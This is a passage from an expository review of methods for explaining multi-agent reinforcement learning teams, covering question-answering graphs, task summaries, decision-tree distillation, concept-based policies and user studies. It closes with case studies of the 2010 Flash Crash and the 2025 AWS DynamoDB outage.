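The software can use the same graph to answer "when", "why not" and "what" questions. For "When do the robots remove the obstacle?", it separates the nodes where they do so from those where they don't. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm then finds a minimal logical rule that distinguishes the two groups. If the robots remove the obstacle only once the fire is out, whether or not anyone has checked the stairs, the rule simplifies to "the fire is out". For "why not", the software compares the situation in the question with those where the action occurs. For "what", it reports the most frequent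 relevant action.

Without restrictions, this method can give odd answers. One answer was that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 either does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. Boggess and colleagues therefore added a filter that keeps only the agents and features relevant to the action. They based the filter on their knowledge that a rescue requires the drone and one ground robot.

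The filter also saves a lot of computation, because the worst-case work grows roughly as 3 to the power of the number of variables. Three robots with six features each have 18 variables, and 3¹⁸ is about 387 million. Keeping only each robot's two features about the victim leaves six variables, and 3⁶ is 729. With four rescue robots, the unfiltered method had not produced an answer to a "when" question after an hour, while the filtered one took 31 milliseconds.

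A drawback is that the need for a partner now comes partly from the researchers' knowledge of the task rather than entirely from the trained policy. If the robots had learned to depend on something unexpected, the filter might remove it.

### Why the team did not follow another plan

An observer may want to ask about a whole sequence of tasks. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, give an example in which robots II and III fight the fire, then I and II remove the obstacle, and finally I and III rescue the victim. Suppose the observer asks why I and II don't remove the obstacle first, after which I rescues the victim alone and II and III fight the fire. The software writes this plan as a logical formula:

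P>0 [◇(obstacle by I and II ∧ ◇(victim by I ∧ ◇ fire by II and III))]

The symbol ◇ means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". The formula is true if some path through the graph completes these tasks in this order with a probability above zero. A program called a model checker searches for such a path, and if it finds one, the software reports that the plan is feasible. Otherwise, the software runs the team again from situations that match as much of the plan as possible, adds any new behavior to the graph, and repeats the search. If there is still no path, it explains the failure as follows:

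1. Find the first task in the plan that no path completes as requested. Here it is the obstacle.
2. Use Quine–McCluskey to find what the situations where the team does complete that task have in common. In all of them, the fire is already out.
3. Report that the fire must come first, correct the plan accordingly, and check it again.
4. Repeat until the plan is feasible. The next failure is the rescue, because robot I needs help from robot III.

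The observer learns that the plan had the wrong order and lacked a partner for the rescue. Stopping at the first failure would have revealed only the problem with the order.

### Summarizing agents that act independently

The earlier methods assume someone can observe the whole team at every step. Many teams have no central coordination or shared clock, so an observer may have only a separate log from each agent. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) introduced Hasse Diagram Summarization (HDS) for such teams. A Hasse diagram shows which items come before which and leaves out any link that the other links already imply.

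Suppose two rescue robots remove an obstacle and rescue a victim together, and do their other tasks alone. Their logs list these tasks:

- Robot 1: obstacle, fire, victim
- Robot 2: stairs, obstacle, door, victim

The HDS algorithm has five steps:

1. Create an empty start node.
2. Go through one robot's log in order. If a task has no node yet, create one and label it with the robot. If it already has a node, add the robot to the label.
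3. Link each task to the next one in that log, and link the start node to the first task.
4. Do the same for every other robot.
5. Remove any link between two nodes if another route leads from the first to the second.

Robot 1's log produces the chain start → obstacle → fire → victim. Robot 2's log adds start → stairs → obstacle and obstacle → door → victim, and puts robot 2 on the labels for the obstacle and the victim. The direct link from the start to the obstacle is now unnecessary, because the route through the stairs also leads there, so step 5 removes it. The result is:

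start → stairs (2) → obstacle (1 and 2) → fire (1) and door (2), in unknown order → victim (1 and 2)

The stairs don't appear in robot 1's log, but the diagram shows that robot 2 checked them before robot 1 began its first task. No path in the diagram connects the fire and the door, so the logs don't show which came first. Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram includes all of each robot's tasks in the right order. This requires each task to have a different name, because a robot repeating a task could otherwise create a loop in the diagram.

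To answer questions, the software combines diagrams from many runs. For "What happens after the fire?", it treats tasks linked directly from the fire as certain and tasks with no fixed order relative to the fire as possible. From this one diagram, the answer would be that the robots rescue the victim and robot 2 may open the door. For "when" questions, the software similarly lists what "must" happen first and what "may" need to.

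The word "must" goes beyond the evidence. Robot 2 might check the stairs first only because it starts next to them. The software could then report the check as a requirement even though the robots could remove the obstacle without it. An investigator would have to prevent the check and rerun the team to find out whether it is necessary.

### What the user studies measured

The three papers include five comparisons between new explanations and a baseline. In each, participants used both, and the researchers varied the order. Participants came from university mailing lists and earned bonuses for correct answers. They also rated the explanations on seven qualities, including satisfaction, completeness and trust.

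| New explanation | Participants | Baseline | Correct answers, new and baseline | Ratings significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task charts (2022) | 116 | Animations of the most probable path | 1.8 and 0.9 of 2 | 1 of 7 |
| Filtered answers (2022) | The same 116 | Unfiltered answers | 5.2 and 2.3 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Answers about plans (2023) | 88 | A single-agent method, adapted | 3.1 and 0.6 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
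| HDS summaries (2026) | 20 | A separate graph for each robot | 4.25 and 3.1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| Answers based on HDS (2026) | 21 | Separate answers for each robot, merged | Significantly more with the new method | 7 of 7 |

In the last study, participants answered two questions of each type ("when", "why not" and "what") with each method. All three types showed very large improvements, of 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations. The ratings in the 2023 study are less convincing than they appear in the table, because the reported Z of −1.6 for understanding and detail corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.11, which is not usually considered significant.

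The gains in correct answers are impressive, but some of the baselines were bound to do badly. In the 2023 study, participants were asked whether a new plan was feasible and could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but participants using the baseline were right only 15% of the time. The baseline explained only the first failure in a plan. In the sample question, the new plan put the fire before the obstacle, as the baseline explanation required, but left robot III out of the rescue. The baseline didn't mention that robot I needs robot III's help with the rescue, so a reader who relied on it would probably answer "yes" when the correct answer was "no". The result is good evidence that an incomplete explanation can be worse than guessing, but weaker evidence of how much a complete one helps.

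Similarly, one sample question in the 21-person study asks which tasks could occur after robot 2 checks the stairs. The HDS answer on the same screen lists both the certain and the possible tasks, while the baseline leaves out the possible ones. The study therefore mostly tested whether people could use this information when they had it.

The 20-person study is a fairer test of whether a summary helps people understand coordination. Participants saw the three most common plans as tables and lists of ordering rules, not as diagrams. They answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to precede another. The baseline highlighted each robot's most likely sequence separately, which can mislead. Suppose a team has three plans:

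| Plan | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fire | Stairs | 30% |
| B | Fire | Victim | 30% |
| C | Stairs | Fire | 40% |

Fighting the fire is the most likely task for each robot, but they never both do it in the same run.

None of the five comparisons included a condition without an explanation, and none asked people to supervise a team while it worked. They are therefore better evidence about which explanation to use than about whether a supervisor needs one.

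### When contrasts help

A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why this plan rather than that one?" The 2023 study didn't test whether the contrast itself helps, because its baseline was also contrastive. The evidence for whether it helps comes from studies of single agents and is mixed.

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) showed 82 people pairs of explanations for an agent crossing a grid with traps and a monster. People tended to prefer explanations of the agent's overall strategy to explanations of its next action. This preference supports answering questions about whole plans, but the study measured only preferences.

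In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) had people predict an agent's moves in a maze. A complete explanation gave the agent's move in every situation. A contrastive explanation replaced the move with "same as Alice" wherever the agent moved like Alice, a player whose simple strategy participants had memorized. The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions.

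Complete explanations led to faster answers than contrastive ones when both were long or when the complete one was shorter. Contrastive explanations were never significantly better, even when they were about half as long. Keeping Alice's strategy in mind may have taken too much effort. This should be less of a problem when both plans are on the screen, as in the 2023 study by Boggess and colleagues.

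Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Contrastive explanations were much shorter than full ones, and there was some evidence that people preferred and trusted them more. But providing an explanation had no clear benefit overall, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

The choice of contrast in an explanation may matter. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that explanations can improve people's decision-making skills by drawing a contrast with the choice the person would probably have made. *ACTER* (2024), however, gave non-experts examples of car crashes in a driving simulation and found that showing them alternative actions that could have prevented a crash did not help them diagnose or correct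 failures better than identifying the actions responsible.

These results are compatible with the idea that a contrast is most useful when it addresses a mistake the person is actually making and doesn't have to be memorized, but I wouldn't treat this as a general rule.

### Feeling informed and predicting correctly

People's ratings of an explanation can fail to reflect a real improvement in their understanding. In the 20-person study, participants answered more questions correctly with HDS but rated it significantly higher only on completeness, even though they knew their scores before giving the ratings.

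Ratings can also be high when people have understood very little. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behavior. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

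| What the explanation contained | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expected | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers based on the description were little better than guesses. When they were "very confident" in those answers, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

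*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem closer to explaining teams. Its agents were a medic and an engineer on a rescue mission, and 29 people predicted an agent's next action. A language model wrote explanations from a simplified set of rules that imitated the agent. With these explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations written from examples of the agent's behavior. These ratios suggest that people predicted less accurately with the example-based explanations than with none.

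Yet people showed no significant preference between the two kinds. Some participants recognized that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy and still liked it as much or more. They also could not reliably spot false statements, so asking users whether an explanation seems right is a poor safeguard.

Prediction tests are a better measure. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests asking people to predict an agent's next action, current sub-goal or final goal. Scoring can also discourage overconfidence. In a 120-person study with the strategy game StarCraft II, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) gave two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong one. Under that rule, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. For a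 team, the questions should also cover how the agents respond to one another, such as what robot 1 will do if robot 2 is late.

Even correct predictions may not be enough when the observer is also a teammate. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), 38 people worked with an agent that reported its status. Performance appeared to be worse at first and to improve faster later, but neither effect was statistically significant. The clearest effect was that spoken explanations weakened the bond people felt with the agent.

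### Large teams and simplified pictures

Boggess and colleagues tested their 2022 methods on up to 19 warehouse robots. The 2023 method handled nine agents with five tasks, and took about two minutes to explain an infeasible plan. The largest tests of HDS used either nine agents with nine tasks or four robots with 19 tasks. All of these tests used grid worlds, and the 21-person study used only four robots and four tasks.

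Readability may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. HDS summarized 100 runs in under a second, but for the four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, its answer to a "when" question listed 153 possible conditions and no certain ones. With nine rescue robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so there was no most common one to show an observer. Boggess and colleagues point out that these diagrams had only six different numbers of links. However, two diagrams with the same number of links can order the tasks quite differently.

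All these methods also describe a simplified version of the policy, which can hide what the observer wants to know. For example, an HDS diagram shows only completed tasks. Pausing at a doorway doesn't complete a task, so the diagram looks the same whether the robot's rule is to wait for its partner or to wait three seconds.

The simplification can also make the 2023 method give a wrong answer. Suppose a team always does its tasks in one of these two orders:

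- Stairs, fire, victim, obstacle
- Fire, stairs, obstacle, victim

The graph records only which tasks each robot has completed, so if the same robots do each task in both cases, the two kinds of run reach the same node after two tasks. The graph then contains the path stairs, fire, obstacle, victim, and the software would label this plan feasible although the team never follows it. Boggess and colleagues state that a "feasible" result is always correct, but their proof relies on every link having occurred in some run, which doesn't guarantee that a single run can contain them all.

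An "infeasible" verdict can be wrong too, because the graph may lack rare behavior. The experiments added only ten runs of up to 50 steps. If the team would follow the plan in 1% of such runs, there is about a 90% chance that it would not do so in any of the ten.

Zhang and colleagues accept that an explanation produced after training may not match how the agent decides, and argue that it only has to be accurate enough to be useful. That standard is reasonable for a supervisor who wants to plan around the robots' usual behavior. An investigator who needs to know why two robots collided should ask for stronger evidence, such as a run in which the team actually follows the plan that the software labels feasible.

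## Replacing trained agents with simpler policies that people can read

Task charts and answers to questions leave the trained policies unchanged and describe a simplified version of them. Another option is to replace each neural network with a policy simple enough for people to read. Each agent then follows its readable policy, so the policy can't misdescribe the agent, though the agent may perform worse than it did with the network. If the networks stay in use, the readable policies explain them only to the extent that the two behave alike.

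### Training a small tree to imitate a network

Decision trees are a common choice of readable policy. Saulières lists 34 works that imitate a trained policy with a simpler model, and half of them use trees. A tree of depth 4 applies at most four threshold tests before it picks an action, and has at most 15 tests and 16 leaves in total.

Researchers call this kind of imitation distillation. A widely used method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018:

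1. Run the trained network and record what it observes and does.
2. Give each recorded situation a weight equal to the expected reward after the network's action minus the expected reward after the worst action. Situations where a mistake would be costly then count for more.
3. Train a tree to predict the network's actions.
4. Let the tree control the agent, record the situations it gets into, and look up what the network would have done in each.
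5. Add these to the data and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performed best.

Step 4 matters because a tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network it imitates never gets into. If a trained robot always keeps to the middle of a corridor, recordings of it don't show how to recover after drifting toward the wall. In a simulation of seven traffic lights, trees trained only on the networks' own runs, without the weights, produced a queue length of 169, compared with 23 for the networks and about 22 for trees trained with the full procedure.

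### Growing the trees together

IVIPER, the simplest extension of VIPER to a team, applies VIPER to one agent at a time while neural networks control the others. Each tree therefore learns to work with expert networks, but it will be used alongside other trees. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced both IVIPER and a method that grows the trees jointly.

MAVIPER collects new situations by running all the trees together, then adds one level to each agent's tree in turn. Before each addition, it predicts what every agent's finished tree will do in each recorded situation and drops the situations where two or more trees are predicted to be wrong. It drops them because one agent's correct action may achieve little if its teammates make mistakes.

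In one test, two defenders had to cover two targets at once while an adversary tried to find out which target was real. In another, two slow predators chased two faster prey. The table gives the results for trees of depth 4 against neural-network opponents.

| What controls the team | Episodes in which defenders covered both targets | Predators' catches per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 90% | 2.54 |
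| Trees grown together | 76% | 1.37 |
| Trees grown separately | 32% | 0.88 |

The tests in the trees suggest that the separately grown defenders did so badly because both focused mostly on the real target. The jointly grown defenders usually divided the two targets between them.

The measure of success is lenient, since covering both targets for a single moment counts as success. The adversary still reached the real target in 71% of episodes against the jointly grown trees, compared with 62% against the networks.

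Milani and colleagues report that when a tree replaces one agent and networks control the rest, trees of depth 6 reach at least 75% of the networks' performance in most settings. When trees of depth 4 controlled both predators, even the jointly grown ones made only 54% as many catches as the networks.

### Faster training and traffic lights

Growing trees jointly is slow. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, HYDRAVIPER, which trains each tree separately but has all the agents learn from the same situations. It weights each situation by how much lower the team's average expected reward would be after the worst joint action than after the networks' joint action. If two robots reach a doorway at the same moment and would collide if both went through, that situation gets a high weight for both.

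All the trees in this comparison had a maximum depth of 4. The traffic simulations reproduce real roads in Cologne and Ingolstadt, with one agent for each set of lights.

| Task and measure | Agents | Networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering targets without colliding, penalty | 3 | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Defending targets, reward | 2 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
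| Cologne traffic, queue length | 3 | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Ingolstadt traffic, queue length | 7 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

Higher is better for the reward, and lower is better for everything else. On the first task, HYDRAVIPER's trees had an 18% higher penalty than the networks but did about as well as MAVIPER's trees. They trained in less than four minutes, compared with almost six hours for MAVIPER's. MAVIPER's advantage over separate training did not extend to the traffic task, where its average queues were the longest.

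Chen and colleagues believe that seven agents is the largest coordinated team for which anyone has trained readable policies. Finding the worst joint action is one obstacle to larger teams, because even seven sets of lights have 1,944 joint actions. Splitting the lights into two neighboring groups reduced the number of joint actions to 72 for the larger group and cut training time by 20%, without hurting performance.

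Neither study asked people to read the trees. Seven trees of depth 4 can contain 105 tests, which a patient person could read. But each tree can have 16 endings, so the seven together allow up to 16⁷, or about 268 million, combinations. Most may never occur, but someone reading the trees separately would have to work out which ones do.

### How closely the trees copy the team

On the Ingolstadt road, HYDRAVIPER's trees produced shorter queues than the networks they were trained to imitate, so they must have made some different decisions. That is welcome in a replacement, but it means the trees do not show exactly how the networks control traffic. Both studies measured how well the trees perform, not how often they choose the same action as the networks.

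Even a high rate of agreement for each agent can leave a poor copy of the team. Suppose that ten trees each match their network's decision 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten match in

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of situations. To match the full joint action 95% of the time, each tree would need to be right about 99.5% of the time.

The trees' errors may not be independent, so if ten trees are each right 95% of the time, the joint action could be right anywhere from 50% of the time, if no two trees ever fail together, to 95%, if they all fail in the same situations. Researchers should therefore measure joint agreement directly. They should also check where the errors fall, because if handoffs make up 5% of an agent's decisions, a tree could get every handoff wrong and still score 95%.

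### Logical rules and scripts

Logical rules are another readable form of policy. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn such rules from examples of what trained agents do. A rule for a warehouse robot might be "lift the shelf if you are under it and someone has ordered it". People first have to supply the vocabulary, such as "under" and "ordered".

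Veronese and colleagues study a single agent at a road intersection, teams in a warehouse, and a game with an adversary. They measure how well the rules fit an agent's actual behavior. They also compare two sets of rules by their wording or meaning, either for one agent at different stages of training or for two agents. They use these measures to find coordination and specialization, but similar rules are weak evidence of coordination. Two robots that both follow "go to the nearest shelf" may keep getting in each other's way, while a cook and a waiter can work together with very different rules.

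In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) turn a team's behavior into a script of joint actions. For four tanks in StarCraft II, the script has the tanks retreat, spread out, advance and then all fire at one enemy at a time. The tanks won 93.2% of games when they followed this script, compared with 93.7% when they used their trained policies. They won only 19.8% when the spreading-out step was removed from the script.

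The script passed this demanding test of a readable description. But it lists times and actions without the conditions that led the agents to act, and chance played little part in this scenario. The 19.8% result also applies only to a fixed script, and the trained tanks might have adapted.

### Decisions that pass through named concepts

Researchers can also build readability into the network from the start. Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, propose concept bottleneck policies, which have two parts. The first turns what the agent observes into estimates of quantities that people can name, such as a teammate's position or the number of tomatoes in a pot. The second chooses an action from those estimates alone. Training minimizes

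reward loss + λ × error in the concept estimates

where λ sets how much accurate concepts matter. Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), gives the detailed results. The agents did as well as ordinary ones when λ was at most 0.5, but in most of the environments they earned nothing when it was 5 or more.

People have to choose the concepts in advance, and a simulator has to supply their true values during training. The estimates can also carry extra information, which is called leakage. For example, an agent might learn to encode something else in small errors in its estimate of a position. Replacing all the estimates with the true values would remove that information. When Grupen did this, rewards fell slightly, so there may have been some leakage.

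Named concepts also let a person correct an agent. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), correcting wrong concept estimates partly made up for the differences between simulation and the real world. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu and Chen, 2025) instead uses concepts during training to divide credit among teammates.

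### Testing whether agents really coordinate

If an agent's action depends on a teammate, changing the agent's estimates about that teammate should hurt the team's performance. Grupen and colleagues tested this in a two-agent cooking game. One kitchen had a full set of ingredients and tools on each side, so the agents could cooperate or work separately.

In one trained pair, one agent fetched tomatoes while the other carried dishes. Replacing both agents' estimates about each other with fixed values made the reward fall sharply. In another pair, each agent cooked on its own side, and the same change had no effect. In a kitchen where a barrier forced the agents to pass items across, the change reduced the reward to almost zero for every pair.

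Setting one concept at a time to a fixed value showed that the cooperating pair relied mainly on which way the teammate was facing. The fixed value might have confused the agents because it was unfamiliar, so Grupen repeated the test with directions the teammate often faced and directions it rarely faced, and the reward dropped in both cases. Agents trained without this concept relied on whether the teammate was holding soup, so the first pair had learned to rely on direction even though the task didn't require it.

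The test can miss coordination that happens through the environment. If a cook watches only the pot, which a partner fills, changing the cook's estimates about the partner will have no effect. This limitation matters in Clean Up, another game Grupen studied, where agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Interventions affected the rewards of agents 1 and 2 in similar ways, which suggested that the two were coordinating.

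Grupen changed every concept for every agent and used a regression to find changes that had similar effects. The regression linked agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution to its estimate of which way agent 4 was facing. Agent 4 was cleaning the river, and agent 1 used both estimates to decide when to move in and eat the new apples. Disturbing either estimate made agent 1 collide with agent 2. Agents 1 and 2 were getting in each other's way rather than coordinating.

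Changing an agent's estimates about itself can reveal whether it contributes. Changing these estimates for one agent that never moved left the reward unchanged. But as with leave-one-out, an agent might also appear to contribute nothing if its partner can take over its work.

### Finding team behaviors that nobody labeled

Trees, rules and concepts all require someone to decide which quantities matter. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) group recorded runs by behavior without choosing these quantities in advance, and without access to the agents' policies or rewards. Their model compresses each run into one set of numbers for the team and another for each agent. It learns to reconstruct the agents' actions from their individual numbers, while keeping those numbers predictable from the team's. Runs with similar behavior end up with similar numbers.

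In a simple test, three agents could each earn rewards by climbing any of three hills. The data contained 25,000 runs from 50 rounds of training. In one group of runs, all three agents went to the top-left hill. In another, agents 0 and 2 went to the bottom-left hill and agent 1 went to the one on the right. Grouping runs by the whole team's behavior shows which of the 27 possible combinations of agents and hills occur, while grouping each agent's behavior separately would not. Two rounds of training produced nearly the same total reward but different team behavior, although agent 1 did the same thing in both.

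In a more complex game of hide-and-seek, the groups closely matched the labels human experts had given to different stages of training. This is good evidence that the method can find behaviors people consider distinct.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* looks for unlabeled behaviors in language-model agents that learn to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The behaviors it found include role-playing and switching between languages.

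A person still has to look at examples from each group of similar runs and describe what they have in common. The groups also don't explain the behavior. When agents 0 and 2 climb the same hill, for example, the groups can't show whether one is following the other.

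## What investigators could explain in three real events

Researchers who train agents in a game can record every run and start another. Investigators of a market crash or an outage have only the surviving records, and somebody else often decides which ones they may see. These limits mattered at least as much as the choice of method in the three events below.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered in 36 minutes, starting at 2:32 p.m. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, found that the E-mini, the share-index future from the Hawkes studies, fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% over the next 23. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated together. Their first findings came on May 18 and their final report on September 30, according to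 the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

The regulators based their account on one large order. A mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 aggressively between 2:41 and 2:44.

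These traders and other intermediaries were also passing contracts back and forth. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, calls this "hot potato volume". It raises trading volume without moving the contracts to anyone willing to hold them for long, and the sell program responded to volume. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so 9% of that volume also grew nearly eightfold. The program's sales could therefore set off trading that made it sell faster.

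The regulators could compare this sale with one in the previous year, the only other time in that period that the same company had sold 75,000 contracts in a day. That sale took more than five hours and took price into account, and no crash followed. This suggests that the speed of the sale mattered, although traders were also far more nervous on May 6. But the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when prices hit bottom at 2:45, just before the exchange's systems paused trading for five seconds. It sold the rest while prices were recovering, so heavy selling by the program alone was not enough to push prices down.

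People interpreted the same report differently. In its headline, FOW attributed the crash to the trade, while CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in a statement, *Crash Cart*, that there was "no one culprit". The report did not name the seller. CNNMoney (2010) notes that other outlets had widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, which replied that possibly 250 other investors had traded the E-mini that day.

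### What the trade records could show

Kirilenko and colleagues had the exchange's record of every regular E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before. For each trade, it listed the time, price, quantity, both accounts, and which account had accepted the other's standing offer. On May 6, 15,422 accounts made about a million trades. The researchers sorted the accounts by behavior because they did not know the rules any of them followed. They classified accounts that traded a lot but held little as intermediaries, and the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. Those 16 accounted for 28.6% of the volume.

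To find out whether the 16 high-frequency traders had triggered the crash, the researchers tested whether the group's behavior changed as prices fell. They used a regression to predict the change in the group's holdings each second from its existing holdings and recent price movements. On the three earlier days, for example, the group bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one step than when it stayed the same. The researchers then added two dozen terms to detect any difference during the fall. Only one was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower participants.

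The regression is evidence only that the 16 accounts did not suddenly start behaving differently. It can't show what would have happened if they had been absent or had followed another rule. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, a short period in which to detect two dozen possible changes. More importantly, agents can help cause an extreme outcome without changing their behavior. The two Amazon booksellers, for example, followed the same rules every day while the price of the fly book rose to $23 million.

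The study also provides weaker support for the regulators' report because the two are not independent. The report's account of the trigger drew partly on an early version of the study, and all four researchers had been CFTC employees or contractors. The data are confidential, and Kirilenko and colleagues think other researchers will probably never be able to check their results. The CFTC later ended academic access to the data, which prevented Kirilenko and colleagues from estimating how much high-frequency trading costs slower traders.

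The trade data that Kirilenko and colleagues used could not have shown canceled orders, because an order that its owner cancels never becomes a trade. In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao with manipulating the E-mini, including on the day of the crash. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of canceling them before anyone can accept them. Large sell orders of this kind can make other traders expect prices to fall. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but the plea did not establish that he had caused the crash.

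Later researchers disagreed about what mattered most. In a 2017 paper, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin found it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, and considered the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices aligned across markets.

More than one of these explanations can be partly true. If the crash needed both an unstable market and a fast seller, each passes the but-for test, and calling one of them "the cause" is a matter of emphasis. The timing and size of the sale are settled, but there is still dispute over how far prices would have fallen without the sale, without the high-frequency traders' responses or without the spoofing. Answering that would require rerunning a market in which thousands of accounts followed private rules.

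### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on October 19, 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, lost their connection to the database service DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. Problems with other services lasted into the next afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* traces the start of the outage to a race, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first.

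To connect to DynamoDB, a customer's computer looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS) and gets back a numerical address. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for these addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that the work continues if one of them fails. On October 19, this happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into long delays.
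2. The Planner went on producing newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor began deleting plans much older than its own.
4. The first Enactor finally applied its old plan over the new one. Its check was by now out of date.
5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and with it every address for the service.
6. The missing plan left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to step in.

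Each Enactor followed its code, and the addresses disappeared because of the order in which two of them acted. The outage would not have started without the delay, or without the clean-up, or if the first Enactor had repeated its check just before applying the plan. Three causes therefore pass the but-for test here too, but nobody disputes how they combined to cause the outage.

### How AWS found the race

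*AWS re:Invent 2025*, posted by Kazuya, is a machine-made transcript of a talk by Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team. Engineers traced the outage to DNS within 50 minutes. One alarm had pointed directly at the cause, but it was lost among hundreds of others. The DNS records had long random names that worked well for automation but slowed down tired people. When AWS finished switching off the automation worldwide, almost six hours after the failure, the engineers knew there was a race condition but not exactly how it worked.

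To find the cause, the engineers had to line up events in large logs from three systems. An AI tool, Amazon Q, flagged an anomaly at 6:49:33 UTC, but the failure had started at 6:48, so the tool had found an effect rather than the cause. The anomaly still narrowed the search, and the engineers then worked out the sequence of events.

Howard also explained the delay, which AWS's summary describes only as unusually high. The Enactors take turns by competing for a lock, and one of them had lost several times in a row. If an Enactor lost half the time, ten straight losses would occur about once in 1,000 sets of ten attempts. Testing could easily miss such a streak, even though it would eventually happen in a system that runs constantly.

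The engineers then built a formal model, a mathematical description of the states the system can reach, and used software to search it for any state that broke a stated rule. The original design passed this check. With the AI tool's help, they compared the model with the code that had been running that day and found that the code no longer matched the design. Some of the differences were only simplifications in the model, but others had made the race possible. They changed the code, repeated the comparison and had a validated fix by October 22.

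This is stronger evidence than a log alone, because it connects the sequence to specific differences in the code and tests whether changing them removes the fault. A formal model can also cover every order of events it allows, whereas a replay would have tested only one. The weakness is that the model may not match the code, and the engineers checked this partly with a tool that had already wrongly reported an effect as the cause.

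### Why the explanation could be short

The AWS explanation fits in six steps partly because one company owned every component. Its engineers could read the rules that each program followed, whereas the regulators in 2010 had to infer traders' rules from their trades. The AWS outcome was also simpler, because an address record is either empty or not, and a single sequence of events emptied this one. Thousands of sales can each contribute a little to a 5.1% fall.

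But the short mechanism explains only the beginning of the outage. AWS had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., after about two and a half hours, while the whole event lasted about 14 and a half. Explaining the rest takes at least three more mechanisms, each set off by the one before. The first was a backlog in the system that manages AWS's physical servers, which took up much of the remaining time. That system must regularly renew a lease on each server, and many leases expired while the database was down. When the database came back, there were so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines to break the loop. The delays then spread to the configuration of new servers, and from there to the checks that decide which servers are healthy.

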